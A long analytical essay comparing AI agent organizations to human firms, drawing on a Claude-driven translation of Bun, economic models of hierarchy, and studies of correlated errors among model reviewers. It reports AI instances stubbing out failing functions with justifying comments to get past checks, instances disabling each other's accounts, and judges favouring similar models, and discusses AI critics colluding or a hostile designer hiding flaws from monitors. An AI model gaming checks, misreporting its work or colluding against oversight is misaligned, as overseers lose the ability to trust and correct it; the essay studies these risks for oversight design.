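When an American officer left Kabul, most of what that officer had learned left too. A trained model doesn't resign, and a developer who has saved it can start it again years later with the same abilities. (A firm that rents its model has less security, since the supplier can withdraw it and so replace the firm's whole staff in a day.)

What an instance learns during a job isn't part of the trained model, so it disappears when the instance ends unless somebody saves it. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and had Claude turn the discussion into a guide. Other instances worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory and recorded this in a table. The instances that did the translation worked from both documents. Such documents serve the same purpose as the files in Weber's account of bureaucracy,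 with the advantage that a developer can make every new instance read them.

Before Sumner merged the new code into the main project, the instances had processed about 113 tokens of input for every token they wrote. Most of that input was text the system had stored from earlier requests. Copying general skill to a new instance takes almost no work, but each instance still has to take in the facts of the job.

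Patel expected future firms to avoid this through merging, in which a central model sends out specialized copies and absorbs what they learn, perhaps by directly changing its internal settings. If that worked, an AI organization could keep the unwritten skill that Nelson and Winter thought firms stored in their employees' habits. Merging is the least supported part of Patel's essay. The instances that translated Bun passed on what they had learned in documents, code and revised instructions, much as people would.

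### Copies as managers and reviewers

A chief executive can't attend every meeting, so firms appoint managers, who may have different aims. Patel imagined replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, and claimed that the principal-agent problem would disappear inside the firm. He thought it would get worse between the firm and its shareholders, who would know far less than the copies.

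Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect such unity in a 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. A firm could save a copy of a well-rested worker, run the worker until it tires, delete it and start again from the saved copy. The firm would get a fresh worker every time, but only if the worker accepted deletion. Shulman argued that competition would therefore favor groups of copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A member with an hour left would still work hard, which would remove the last-period problem in Cremer's model of careers. Shulman thought such groups might make global cooperation easier, but might also be better able to override human values.

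Shulman's argument is about emulated people under competitive selection, and he had no such groups to study. It also depends on more than copying, because two copies that begin with the same values may still pursue different ends if somebody gives them different jobs. In Anthropic's experiment, the three instances of one model that disabled each other's accounts had conflicting orders. Even copies with the same aim can misunderstand one another, as Williamson's account of control loss would predict.

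Sumner found that an instance's role mattered too. He describes the Claude that writes a piece of code as wanting it accepted, as a human programmer does. He therefore had separate instances review the code. They saw only the proposed changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a line that would have freed the same memory twice, although the code had compiled cleanly.

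Copying makes this kind of supervision cheap. The 64 instances fixed compiler errors in groups of four, in which one wrote a fix, two reviewed it and one applied the reviewers' corrections. Few firms would pay for two reviewers per programmer. However, a copy may not be a good judge of another copy's work, because both may make the same mistakes.

### Do copies need a hierarchy?

In a model published in 2000, the economist Luis Garicano explained hierarchies by the cost of acquiring knowledge. Teaching everyone to solve rare, difficult problems would be wasteful, so firms teach most workers to solve the common ones and pass the rest up to someone who knows more.

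Suppose an ordinary worker can solve a share $z$ of problems, and helping with one problem takes an expert a fraction $h$ of the time a worker spends on it. An expert can then support

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers. If $z$ is 0.8 and $h$ is 0.1, that is 50 workers. The table compares ways of organizing 51 people when an expert can solve 95% of problems and each person who does production work handles one.

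| Arrangement | People with expert training | Problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| 51 ordinary workers | 0 | 40.8 |
| 50 ordinary workers and one expert who helps them | 1 | 47.5 |
| 51 experts, each working alone | 51 | 48.5 |

The hierarchy solves almost as many problems as 51 experts would, while only one person needs expert training. But the expert has to be easy to reach. If help took as long as the original work, one expert could support only five workers.

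With AI models, the last row costs little more to arrange than the others, because a developer can train an expert model once and then run any number of copies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) extends Garicano's framework by assuming that firms can turn computing power into agents with equal knowledge. In the paper's model, no firm uses AI both as workers and as the expert above them. If an AI worker can't solve a problem, the AI expert can't either, so the firm would do better to have the expert work on a different problem.

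Part of Garicano's reason for hierarchy still applies where members differ. Firms in the economic model use AI workers under people who know more than the AI, and AI experts above people who know less. A hierarchy made only of AI can also save money if one model is much cheaper than another. Suppose a small model costs $1 per problem and solves 80%, while a large one costs $20 and solves 95%, including everything the small one can. Using the large model for everything costs $20 per problem. Trying the small one first gives the same result for an average of $5 ($1 plus a fifth of $20). If the large model cost only $1.20, trying the small one first would cost $1.24, so the firm should use the large one for everything. The saving also depends on the small model's failures being easy to recognize.

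Two members may also know different things, without either knowing more overall. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *The Turing Valley*, studied people and machines with different strengths, and noted that the same mathematics could describe two types of AI model. Suppose that out of 100 problems, only the first model can solve 50, only the second can solve 30, both can solve ten and neither can solve the last ten. Nobody can tell in advance which model can solve a given problem. If the second model took problems at random, it would solve 40% of them. If it took only those the first model had failed to solve, it would solve 30 out of 40, or 75%. The two might do even better by combining their knowledge on problems that neither can solve alone. But Ide and Talamàs think that AI models probably differ less from each other in this way than they do from people, which makes this a weaker reason for hierarchy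 among models.

Cursor's planners were still useful, because no instance could keep the whole browser in its context and because the workers needed coordination to avoid duplicating work. Being able to copy instances easily doesn't solve either problem, and having more copies makes duplication worse. The planners' job was to pass tasks down, unlike the experts in Garicano's model, who take the hard problems that workers pass up. An AI organization may therefore need levels for coordination even when it doesn't need senior experts.

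### What one supervisor faces in a day

The translation of Bun took 11 days from the start to the merge, and Sumner supervised it alone.

| Measure | Whole project | Average per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lines of original Zig code, without comments | 535,496 | about 48,700 |
| Lines added in the final change | 1,009,272 | about 91,800 |
| Separate sets of changes | 6,502 | about 590 |

At the peak, the instances wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. If Sumner could check 500 lines an hour, he would need 23 eight-hour days to read each day's new code, and about a working year to read all the code once. Even a one-minute look at each set of changes would take him nearly ten hours a day.

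Sumner read a good deal of the code, but he mostly supervised the process that produced it. Some instances that were supposed to fix compiler errors instead replaced the faulty functions with empty ones and added long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Correcting a habit across a department of 64 people would usually take longer.

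The method depended on an unusually good set of checks. Bun already had tests with more than a million checks, written in a language that didn't need to change, and the new program's behavior could be compared with the original's, but a supervisor of a new product would have neither the tests nor an original. The account also comes from an employee of Anthropic, which makes Claude, though other people can inspect the result. Willison found traces of the Rust version in his installed copy of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

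### Why reviews can't stay on the calendar

Quarterly reviews and annual audits work partly because an organization of people can do only so much between them. If mistakes are equally likely at any time, a quarterly review finds one after about six weeks on average. In six weeks, a team of three engineers might build a few components on top of a bad decision, and they can usually redo them.

Sumner estimated that the translation would have taken three engineers about a year. On that estimate, the instances worked roughly 33 times as fast as the team. To catch mistakes after the same amount of work as it would for the team, a quarterly review would have to happen every 2.8 days, and an annual audit would happen once, at the end of the project. The project grew by an average of about 30,000 lines in the eight hours a supervisor might be asleep each night.

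Hanson expected em bosses to keep up by running faster than their subordinates. A developer can do something similar by having models review each change before the others build on it, as Sumner did. But the person responsible for the system can't run any faster, so they have to decide in advance which events should stop the work, such as a failed test, a certain amount of spending or an irreversible action. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated companies, most regulators adopt new technology more slowly than the firms they regulate, while one country experiments with automated regulators. The story illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how well the remedy would work.

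More frequent reviews are not enough, because some evidence arrives only at human speed. After Sumner merged the new code, 19 faults came to light that the old version didn't have. In one, a safety check contained a step that the program needed. The developers' version ran the check but the users' version left it out, so the program failed for some users. A reviewer working 33 times as fast doesn't get customer complaints 33 times sooner. For a power station or a school, the evidence that matters may take years to appear, however quickly AI members draw up the plans. An organization that acts much faster than its results come in has to limit what it commits to in the meantime. Sumner did this by separating the merge from the official release, so people could try the new version before Bun's developers recommended it to everyone.

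### Tests, records and resets

Speed and copying also help supervisors. An employer learns how a new manager handles a crisis when one occurs, but a developer can test thousands of copies of a model in a simulated crisis beforehand. About 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs. The test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in the real job, so the simulation must resemble that job closely.

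A developer can also replay a decision. If it has saved everything a model received, it can run the model again from the same point, change one message and see whether the decision changes. Vaid's experiments on cheating relied on such comparisons. Valukas had to reconstruct General Motors' decisions partly from witnesses' memories of meetings years earlier, and no inquiry could rerun the 2005 committee's meeting to test whether one extra fact about airbags would have changed its decision.

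Complete records don't guarantee that anyone will look at them. The instances that translated Bun wrote 690 million tokens before the merge. If a token is about three quarters of a word, one person would need around 17 years of full-time work to read them. In practice, other models would have to search the records, and somebody would have to decide what to look for.

Resetting a member is easier still. A firm has to retrain or dismiss an employee who has picked up a bad habit, but a developer can end the instance and start a clean one, as the fresh agents in Vaid's experiment showed. A reset doesn't undo emails or payments the instance has already sent, though, and it erases anything useful the instance learned but didn't write down. A developer who wants to investigate should save the instance first.

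### Organizations that no longer need staff

Employees can also refuse orders that fall outside Barnard's zone of indifference, so executives depend on their consent. A model may refuse orders too, but its developer can retrain it to accept more of them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) builds a larger argument on this kind of dependence. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A firm needs workers, and a government needs officials, soldiers and people who earn enough to pay taxes, so both have reason to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and content. That reason weakens if AI does the work instead. Firms might automate just to keep up with competitors, and institutions could end up neglecting people and acting too fast for people to oversee them, even if no AI system disobeyed an order or seized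 power.

Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, governments that get most of their income from a resource such as oil. These governments rely less on taxing their citizens, and many are less responsive to the public. The comparison is suggestive, but income isn't the only factor, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument leaves out conflict. In Jedlička's reading, they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organize long before it happens, and the resulting struggle could change which systems firms and governments adopt. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But workers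 can stop production by striking only while the firm still needs them. Votes, courts and protests don't depend on employment in the same way, so they become more important as automation spreads.

Another critical piece, the online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, estimates that the danger is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power, though this is a personal judgment. It also suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they appear. That would be easier if the problems had quick, visible effects, but a government's need for its citizens could decline for years before it mistreated any of them.

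People might also keep their share of the wealth without working, by owning investments in the whole economy or through taxes on AI. A commenter who defended the argument in *Also very rough response* doubted that anyone could easily buy a share of the entire economy, and held that the convincing versions of the argument don't require AI to disobey its developers. If AI does what its developers want, the outcome depends on whether the institutions that control it still have reason to care about everyone else. Ownership and taxes would help only while a government was willing to enforce them, so it is risky to wait until a government no longer needs its citizens before writing their claims into law.

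## Differences in kind: members that are nearly identical

Two people who check the same report bring different training, habits and worries to it, so one often notices what the other missed. Two instances of one model differ much less, so they are more likely to make mistakes on the same cases. These *correlated errors* reduce the value of every check. Developers can add reviewers to an AI organization very cheaply, but an extra reviewer is useful only if it catches mistakes that the others miss.

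### What a second reviewer adds

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining the judgments of a pair of fallible reviewers. In what the paper calls a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. In a *polyarchy*, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and one approval is enough. A market works this way when a second company takes up a product idea that the first turned down.

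Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 64% | 9% |
| Either can approve, independent errors | 96% | 51% |
| Either arrangement, identical errors | 80% | 30% |

If good and bad projects are equally common, and a bad one loses as much as a good one earns, the organization does best here by requiring both approvals, because these reviewers approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones. If the reverse were true, it would do better to accept a single approval.

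If the reviewers are identical, it makes no difference whether they are arranged as a hierarchy or a polyarchy, and the organization pays for two reviews to get the results of one. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) assumed that reviewers make independent errors. They also showed that each reviewer in a hierarchy should apply a lower standard than one in a polyarchy, because someone else will check the project too. A developer who lowers the standard for that reason, and then uses two copies of the same reviewer, may let through more bad projects than a single strict reviewer would.

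Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between independent and identical. If each misses a share $q$ of flaws, and $r$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$q^2 + r\,q(1-q)$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The table shows the results when each reviewer misses 10% of flaws.

| Correlation, $r$ | Flaws both reviewers miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
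|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A third reviewer can add even less. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 because 6.25% of flaws are invisible to every copy, while each copy misses 4% of the other flaws at random. Two copies then miss 6.4% of flaws, as in the table. A third reduces this to about 6.26%, and adding more copies can't bring it below 6.25%.

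### When copies vote

Voting has the same limit. In the Hanoi experiment, votes removed the slips that instances made at random, but they can't correct a step that most instances get wrong in the same way. If one step in a million is like this, the chance that a million-step task contains none of them is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

The task therefore succeeds at most about 37% of the time, however many votes the system collects.

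Such steps are hard to find in advance. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested their model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. But if one step in a million had this problem, a sample of that size would include no such step 99 times in 100. In the full run, before the system discarded suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would explain.

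A shared mistake nearly caused trouble on the move that took 18 votes. Two of the wrong sample answers moved the same disk illegally to the same peg, but listed the disks on that peg in different orders. The system counted only exact matches, so it split the votes for the illegal move between them. The right answer won, and further samples confirmed its lead.

On questions that call for knowledge, much less of the error may be random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates, the kind of quick calculation someone might use to guess how many piano tuners work in Chicago. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. A standard formula for the number of independent answers that $n$ correlated ones are worth is

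$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

By this formula, 30 answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent answers. Answers from different small models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 of them are worth about 1.65 independent answers. Mistakes in the answer key could also make models appear to err together, but removing the suspect questions made little difference.

### How alike real models are

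Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one set of questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

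These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they aren't values of $r$ in the reviewer formula. They matter most for voting, where wrong answers can win only if they match. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option attracts people too.

More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models came from the same company. On the first set, their regression implies that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On the second set, sharing a company and sharing an architecture (the model's basic design) each added about seven points, while the same increase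 in accuracy added five.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For example, if two models are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 81% of answers. If they instead agree on 90%, they score about 0.46. This example leaves out the probability a model gives to each option, which CAPA also uses. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate groups had higher scores, so their mistakes were more alike.

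In the same study, judge models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). This bias has the same effect as a supervisor siding with the staff, but it doesn't require any exchange of favors.

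*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

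Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three sets of questions. However, the answer key was the majority view of the same group, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as a right answer. The estimate may therefore overstate how independent people are.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cited 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. But some of the models' correlation could come from agreeing on reasonable odds. Two forecasters who both give coin tosses even odds have perfectly correlated errors, because their forecasts miss by the same amount each time.

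Two strong models can be safer than two weak ones even if the strong models' mistakes are more similar. Suppose two weak reviewers each miss 10% of flaws with a correlation of 0.3, and two strong ones each miss 3% with a correlation of 0.6. The weak pair lets through 3.7% of flaws and the strong pair 1.8%. But the second reviewer is less useful in the strong pair, because it catches 39% of the first one's misses, compared with 63% in the weak pair. Kim, Goel and their colleagues studied models that are now old, so it isn't certain that mistakes have kept getting more similar in the strongest models of late 2026.

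### Slow learners and newcomers

An organization also learns from its members, and it has less to learn if they all believe the same things. James March, Simon's co-author on *Organizations*, simulated this in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991).

The simulation has 30 yes-or-no facts about the world. Each of 50 members starts with a random view of each fact (yes, no or no opinion), and none of them observes the facts directly. The organization has a "code", a kind of handbook, which starts out blank. In each round, members who disagree with the handbook have a fixed chance of adopting its answer, and the handbook moves toward the majority view among members who have more of the facts right than it does.

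Everyone eventually holds the same beliefs, but some of those beliefs can be false. March found that the final beliefs were more accurate when members adopted the handbook's views slowly. Fast learners gain at first, because the handbook is more accurate than the average member, but they also give up correct beliefs before those beliefs reach the handbook. A group that mixed fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. Slow learners contributed most of this improvement, although most of the benefit went to the fast learners.

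Turnover could also improve the handbook, because new recruits knew less than the people they replaced but knew some things the handbook lacked. A moderate rate of turnover helped when members learned quickly and hurt when they learned slowly. March then gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every round. With a fixed staff, the handbook became more accurate for a while, then declined until it was no better than chance, because it stopped changing once everyone agreed. With a 10% chance of replacing each member per round, it stayed moderately accurate.

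Later simulations have supported parts of this. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* modeled more features of real organizations and also found that a little turnover offsets the harm of fast learning. *Cautious Exploitation* found that changing beliefs slowly works well in many settings, even when an organization mostly sticks to familiar options.

Worker models that receive a project's guide and follow it at once are like March's fastest learners. Each new instance is a kind of recruit, but it arrives with the same beliefs as every earlier one. Under March's rules, 50 members with identical starting beliefs can add no more to the handbook than one of them could. On average, one member has ten facts right, ten wrong and ten blank. Once those beliefs are in the handbook, learning stops, and turnover doesn't restart it because each recruit arrives with the same beliefs. Developers would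 have to create variety deliberately, perhaps by having some instances attempt a problem before they read the guide.

Goel and colleagues found a related effect in real models. When they trained a stronger model on a weaker one's answers, it improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

March's result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can check the facts. If a software project has good tests, identical workers can still discover that the handbook is wrong, because the program fails. Variety matters more when such evidence is slow or missing. March also assumed that the organization can tell which members know more than the handbook, which is often the hardest part.

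### What uniform members do well

The similarity that makes copies poor reviewers can also help them work together. Suppose ten people each write one part of a program from an instruction that has two possible readings, and each independently has a 90% chance of choosing the usual one. All ten will choose the same reading only 35% of the time. Ten copies that always choose the same reading will write parts that fit together, although the client may have meant the other one.

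March observed that standardized work and close coordination make performance more reliable. Reliability helps a firm avoid coming last among its competitors, but it can reduce its chance of coming first. A company that builds power stations may therefore want more uniformity than one looking for a new drug.

A shared mistake is also easier to correct, because one change of instructions can reach every instance, as it did in Sumner's project. But until somebody notices the mistake, it affects every part of the organization.

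Suppose a clerk in each of 1,000 offices has to answer the same question, and each clerk gets such questions wrong 1% of the time. If the clerks are independent, about ten will get it wrong. If they are identical, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that they all will. The average number of errors is ten in both cases. Identical clerks are much better if a single error would ruin the whole project, since independent clerks would almost never all be right. Identical clerks are worse if the organization could tolerate ten errors but not 1,000.

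The second problem matters in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with up to 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random. Some of the agreement was presumably justified, since some applicants suited the job better than others. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that applicants can benefit on average when firms agree, because those who get offers have more firms to choose from.

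### Mixing models, prompts and information

Using models from different companies, the usual remedy for correlated errors, seems to help less than people expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models in pairs and counted how often both accepted the same false statement. They used a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

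The reviewer formula shows why the gain was small. A lower correlation reduces only the second term, and a more varied pair may include a weaker model, which raises the first. More accurate readings helped more. When Gorbett and colleagues used the first type of classifier instead of the models' own yes-or-no answers, the share of false statements that both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, even though the errors were at least as correlated.

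Kohli's panel gave a similar result. Judges from the same company were only slightly more alike than judges from different ones, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel's effective number of independent votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

A majority vote can also discard a correct answer that one of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A better way of choosing among the answers could recover some of the correct ones, but it couldn't help on questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured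 how often that happens across 67 models. On open-ended mathematics and code, models all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs would suggest.

Choosing models by how differently they behave works better than choosing them by company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests and more right answers on nine. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.2 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on one test. On the hardest test, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more unanswered. Part of the benefit was therefore that disagreement between the models revealed when the group didn't know the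 answer. This is valuable before an irreversible action, because the system can stop and ask somebody.

Rewording the prompt, reordering the options or adding randomness to the answers barely helped Kohli's panel, whose nine votes were still worth about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording prompts to avoid mistakes on particular steps. This could help if the wording causes the mistake, as when an instance misreads a list, but not if the model doesn't know a fact it needs.

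Giving reviewers different information is the most promising of the three remedies, but these studies didn't test it, because their models all judged the same material. Any number of copies reading General Motors' parts record would have missed the change to the ignition switch, which an outside expert found by taking switches apart. One instance could read a program while another runs it, so a flaw that looks harmless to both in the code may still show up as a failure. The two instances can reason alike, as long as the second sees something the first didn't and its finding reaches someone who acts on it.

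A developer can also look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model separately about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share a mistake, and the developer can tell this without knowing the right answer. On three sets of questions, 8% to 37% of the statements that pairs of models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. The check misses any mistake that both models make consistently.

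A developer can estimate the correlation between two reviewers' misses in its own system by planting known flaws and counting how many each reviewer misses and how many both miss. If each reviewer misses 10% of the flaws, and 6% are missed by both, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56. The estimate applies only to the kinds of flaw the developer thought to plant.

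## What AI safety researchers have inferred from firms

AI safety researchers have drawn very different conclusions from firms. The engineer Eric Drexler finds the precedent reassuring, because institutions do ambitious work without putting one member in charge of everything. Others suspect that building a system from short-sighted parts only moves the long-range planning somewhere less obvious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, thinks firms are a poor guide to what advanced AI could do. In several recent papers, researchers mostly propose borrowing firms' management methods.

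### Institutions as reassurance

Much early writing about the dangers of AI imagined a single, very capable agent that makes plans and carries them out itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of AI systems that each do a particular kind of task, such as developing new AI systems. Together, these systems could be as capable as the imagined agent, even if none of them were an agent of that kind.

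In 2023 Drexler proposed the *open agency model*, which gives this idea a structure borrowed from institutions. Suppose a company wants to build a factory. Several AI models propose designs, others criticize them, and people use the criticisms to help choose a design. Specialized agents then each carry out part of the work on a fixed budget and schedule, while separate systems monitor them and report back. Another of his essays, *Role Architectures*, points out that every large human effort has divided roles in a similar way.

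We can write the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions already complete ambitious projects by giving planning, choice, execution and auditing to different members.
2. AI systems can fill these roles by doing bounded tasks.
3. The AI systems will not join forces to defeat the checks on them.
4. Therefore, people can use very capable AI on ambitious projects without having to trust any one system.

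Human history supports the claim about institutions, but it is mainly evidence that people in separate roles can finish a large project. General Motors also separated design, investigation and legal claims, and that separation helped a fatal defect go unfixed for a decade.

A system whose workers do only bounded tasks can still plan far ahead. *Role Architectures* notes that "proposing long-term plans can be a short-term episodic task". A model could write a forty-year plan for an electricity grid in an hour and then stop, and the system that carried it out could be as far-sighted as any utility company. Drexler's proposal keeps this foresight but removes any member that persists and could pursue the plan for its own reasons. Stored memory partly undoes that removal, because a new instance can pick up an aim from an earlier one's notes. Drexler therefore wants any stored information to be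 in a form people can read and audit.

### One very capable part

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that when work is divided among services, either none of them can do the difficult thinking, and the system can't solve the problems people most want solved, or one of them can, and that service alone raises the whole alignment problem. If the company in the example wanted a drug that no chemist could invent, some model would have to invent it, and limiting that model to design work wouldn't make it any less capable.

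This is not a serious objection to Drexler's proposal, because he doesn't rely on the components being weak. He wrote that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. On his view, the drug designer may be brilliant, but it can only submit a proposal. Other systems criticize the proposal, people decide whether to accept it, and different agents make the drug in small steps that people can stop.

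After this reply, the disagreement is about whether the critics can recognize a bad proposal from a designer that may understand the subject better than they do. If the designer is hostile, a critic's average miss rate is the wrong measure, because the designer can choose flaws that the critic would miss. A critic that catches 90% of ordinary mistakes may catch none of these. If the critic is a copy of the designer, the designer can find such flaws by working out which ones it would miss itself.

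### Would the parts collude?

Drexler's argument also fails if the critics notice the flaw but don't report it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which reprints part of his 2019 report, lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table applies them to an ordinary team of coding agents that all run the same model.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Copies that share a codebase |
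|---|---|---|
| Few members | Many members | Either |
| A scheme that survives some defectors | A scheme that any defector can ruin | Depends on who reads the objections |
| Similar members | Members with different histories and aims | Similar |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | Often free, through shared files |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can't observe | Repeated and often visible |
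| Common knowledge of these conditions | No such common knowledge | Depends on the prompts |

Suppose 20 critics review a harmful plan, each has a 20% chance of exposing it, and one exposure is enough to stop it. If the critics decide independently, the plan survives about 1% of the time ($0.8^{20}$). If they are identical and all decide the same way, it survives 80% of the time. Drexler's argument depends on varied critics, and a developer who fills every role with one model loses most of the protection.

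Some critics of the proposal think variety would not be enough to prevent collusion. If 20 systems are far more intelligent than the people supervising them, and all 20 would gain by cooperating, they may find a way to. They might not even have to communicate, since each could predict whether the others would cooperate and do the same. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* calls arguments that collusion is inevitable "ill-founded", since developers can choose the conditions and have practical reasons to choose ones that hinder collusion. For example, they already want varied proposals and adversarial reviews because these improve the answers.

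Nobody can settle this by experiment yet, because the dispute is about systems much more capable than their supervisors. Drexler's case looks fairly good for a large, varied panel that answers one question at a time, but much weaker for two copies of a model that debate each other repeatedly. He also drew up the list for systems that answer questions. Agents that carry out a project have to share files and respond to each other's work, which restores some of the conditions that help collusion.

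Harm doesn't require collusion either. In the experiments with AI consultancies, teams broke rules that single agents followed, mostly because constraints got lost or members deferred to each other.

### Competition for budgets

Drexler expects limits on time and money to keep each unit from seeking power. Another objection is that somebody has to set the limits, and that units may compete for higher ones even if none of them wants money. If the units that report the best results get bigger budgets, the system will come to consist mostly of units that are good at reporting results.

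Suppose ten planning services start with equal budgets and do equally good work, but one overstates its results by 10%. In each round, the system sets each service's budget in proportion to its previous budget multiplied by its reported results. After 25 rounds, the service that exaggerates has about 55% of the total budget. A government department might take 25 years to complete that many rounds, but an AI system could do it in a day.

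Drexler's *Role Architectures* acknowledges the underlying problem that people spread the systems whose results appeal to them, which favors systems that affect the world even "without intent or planning". An independent audit would help if it checked real results, but the auditors' budgets would need protection from the same pressure.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) relays a related worry that AI services may help people who pursue profit more than people who pursue the public good. Companies can easily measure profit or clicks, so AI services will probably be good at raising them, but real value to users is vaguer. This is the problem of the machine operator's bonus on a larger scale. Separating the roles wouldn't solve it, because every role could work perfectly towards the wrong measure.

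In 2019 Drexler wrote that the services approach would ease but not solve the problem of controlling general agents, and that the services could help bad actors. His *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) compares an orchestrator to a prime contractor and warns that an orchestrator with very limited abilities of its own could direct enormous resources. The essay estimates that the computing power needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models a tenth of that size, since training compute rises with the square of the size. A regulator who inspected only the largest models could therefore miss a powerful organization of small ones.

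### Does imitating a group remove the long horizon?

Drexler proposes giving capable models short tasks. Another proposal is to make the model itself short-sighted and get foresight from an imaginary group of people.

Suppose Anna has to decide whether her town should build a dam. She can send smaller questions, such as how much the river floods, to copies of herself, and each copy can do the same. Researchers call this group HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". The name includes itself because each copy can consult a group of the same kind. If each person asks ten questions and the chain goes five levels below Anna, the group has 111,111 members, including her.

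Nobody could assemble such a group, but a developer might train a model to predict its answers. The model would be a myopic agent that aimed only to match what the group would say about the current question, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone now for a later gain. It would still recommend a hundred-year plan for the river if the group would.

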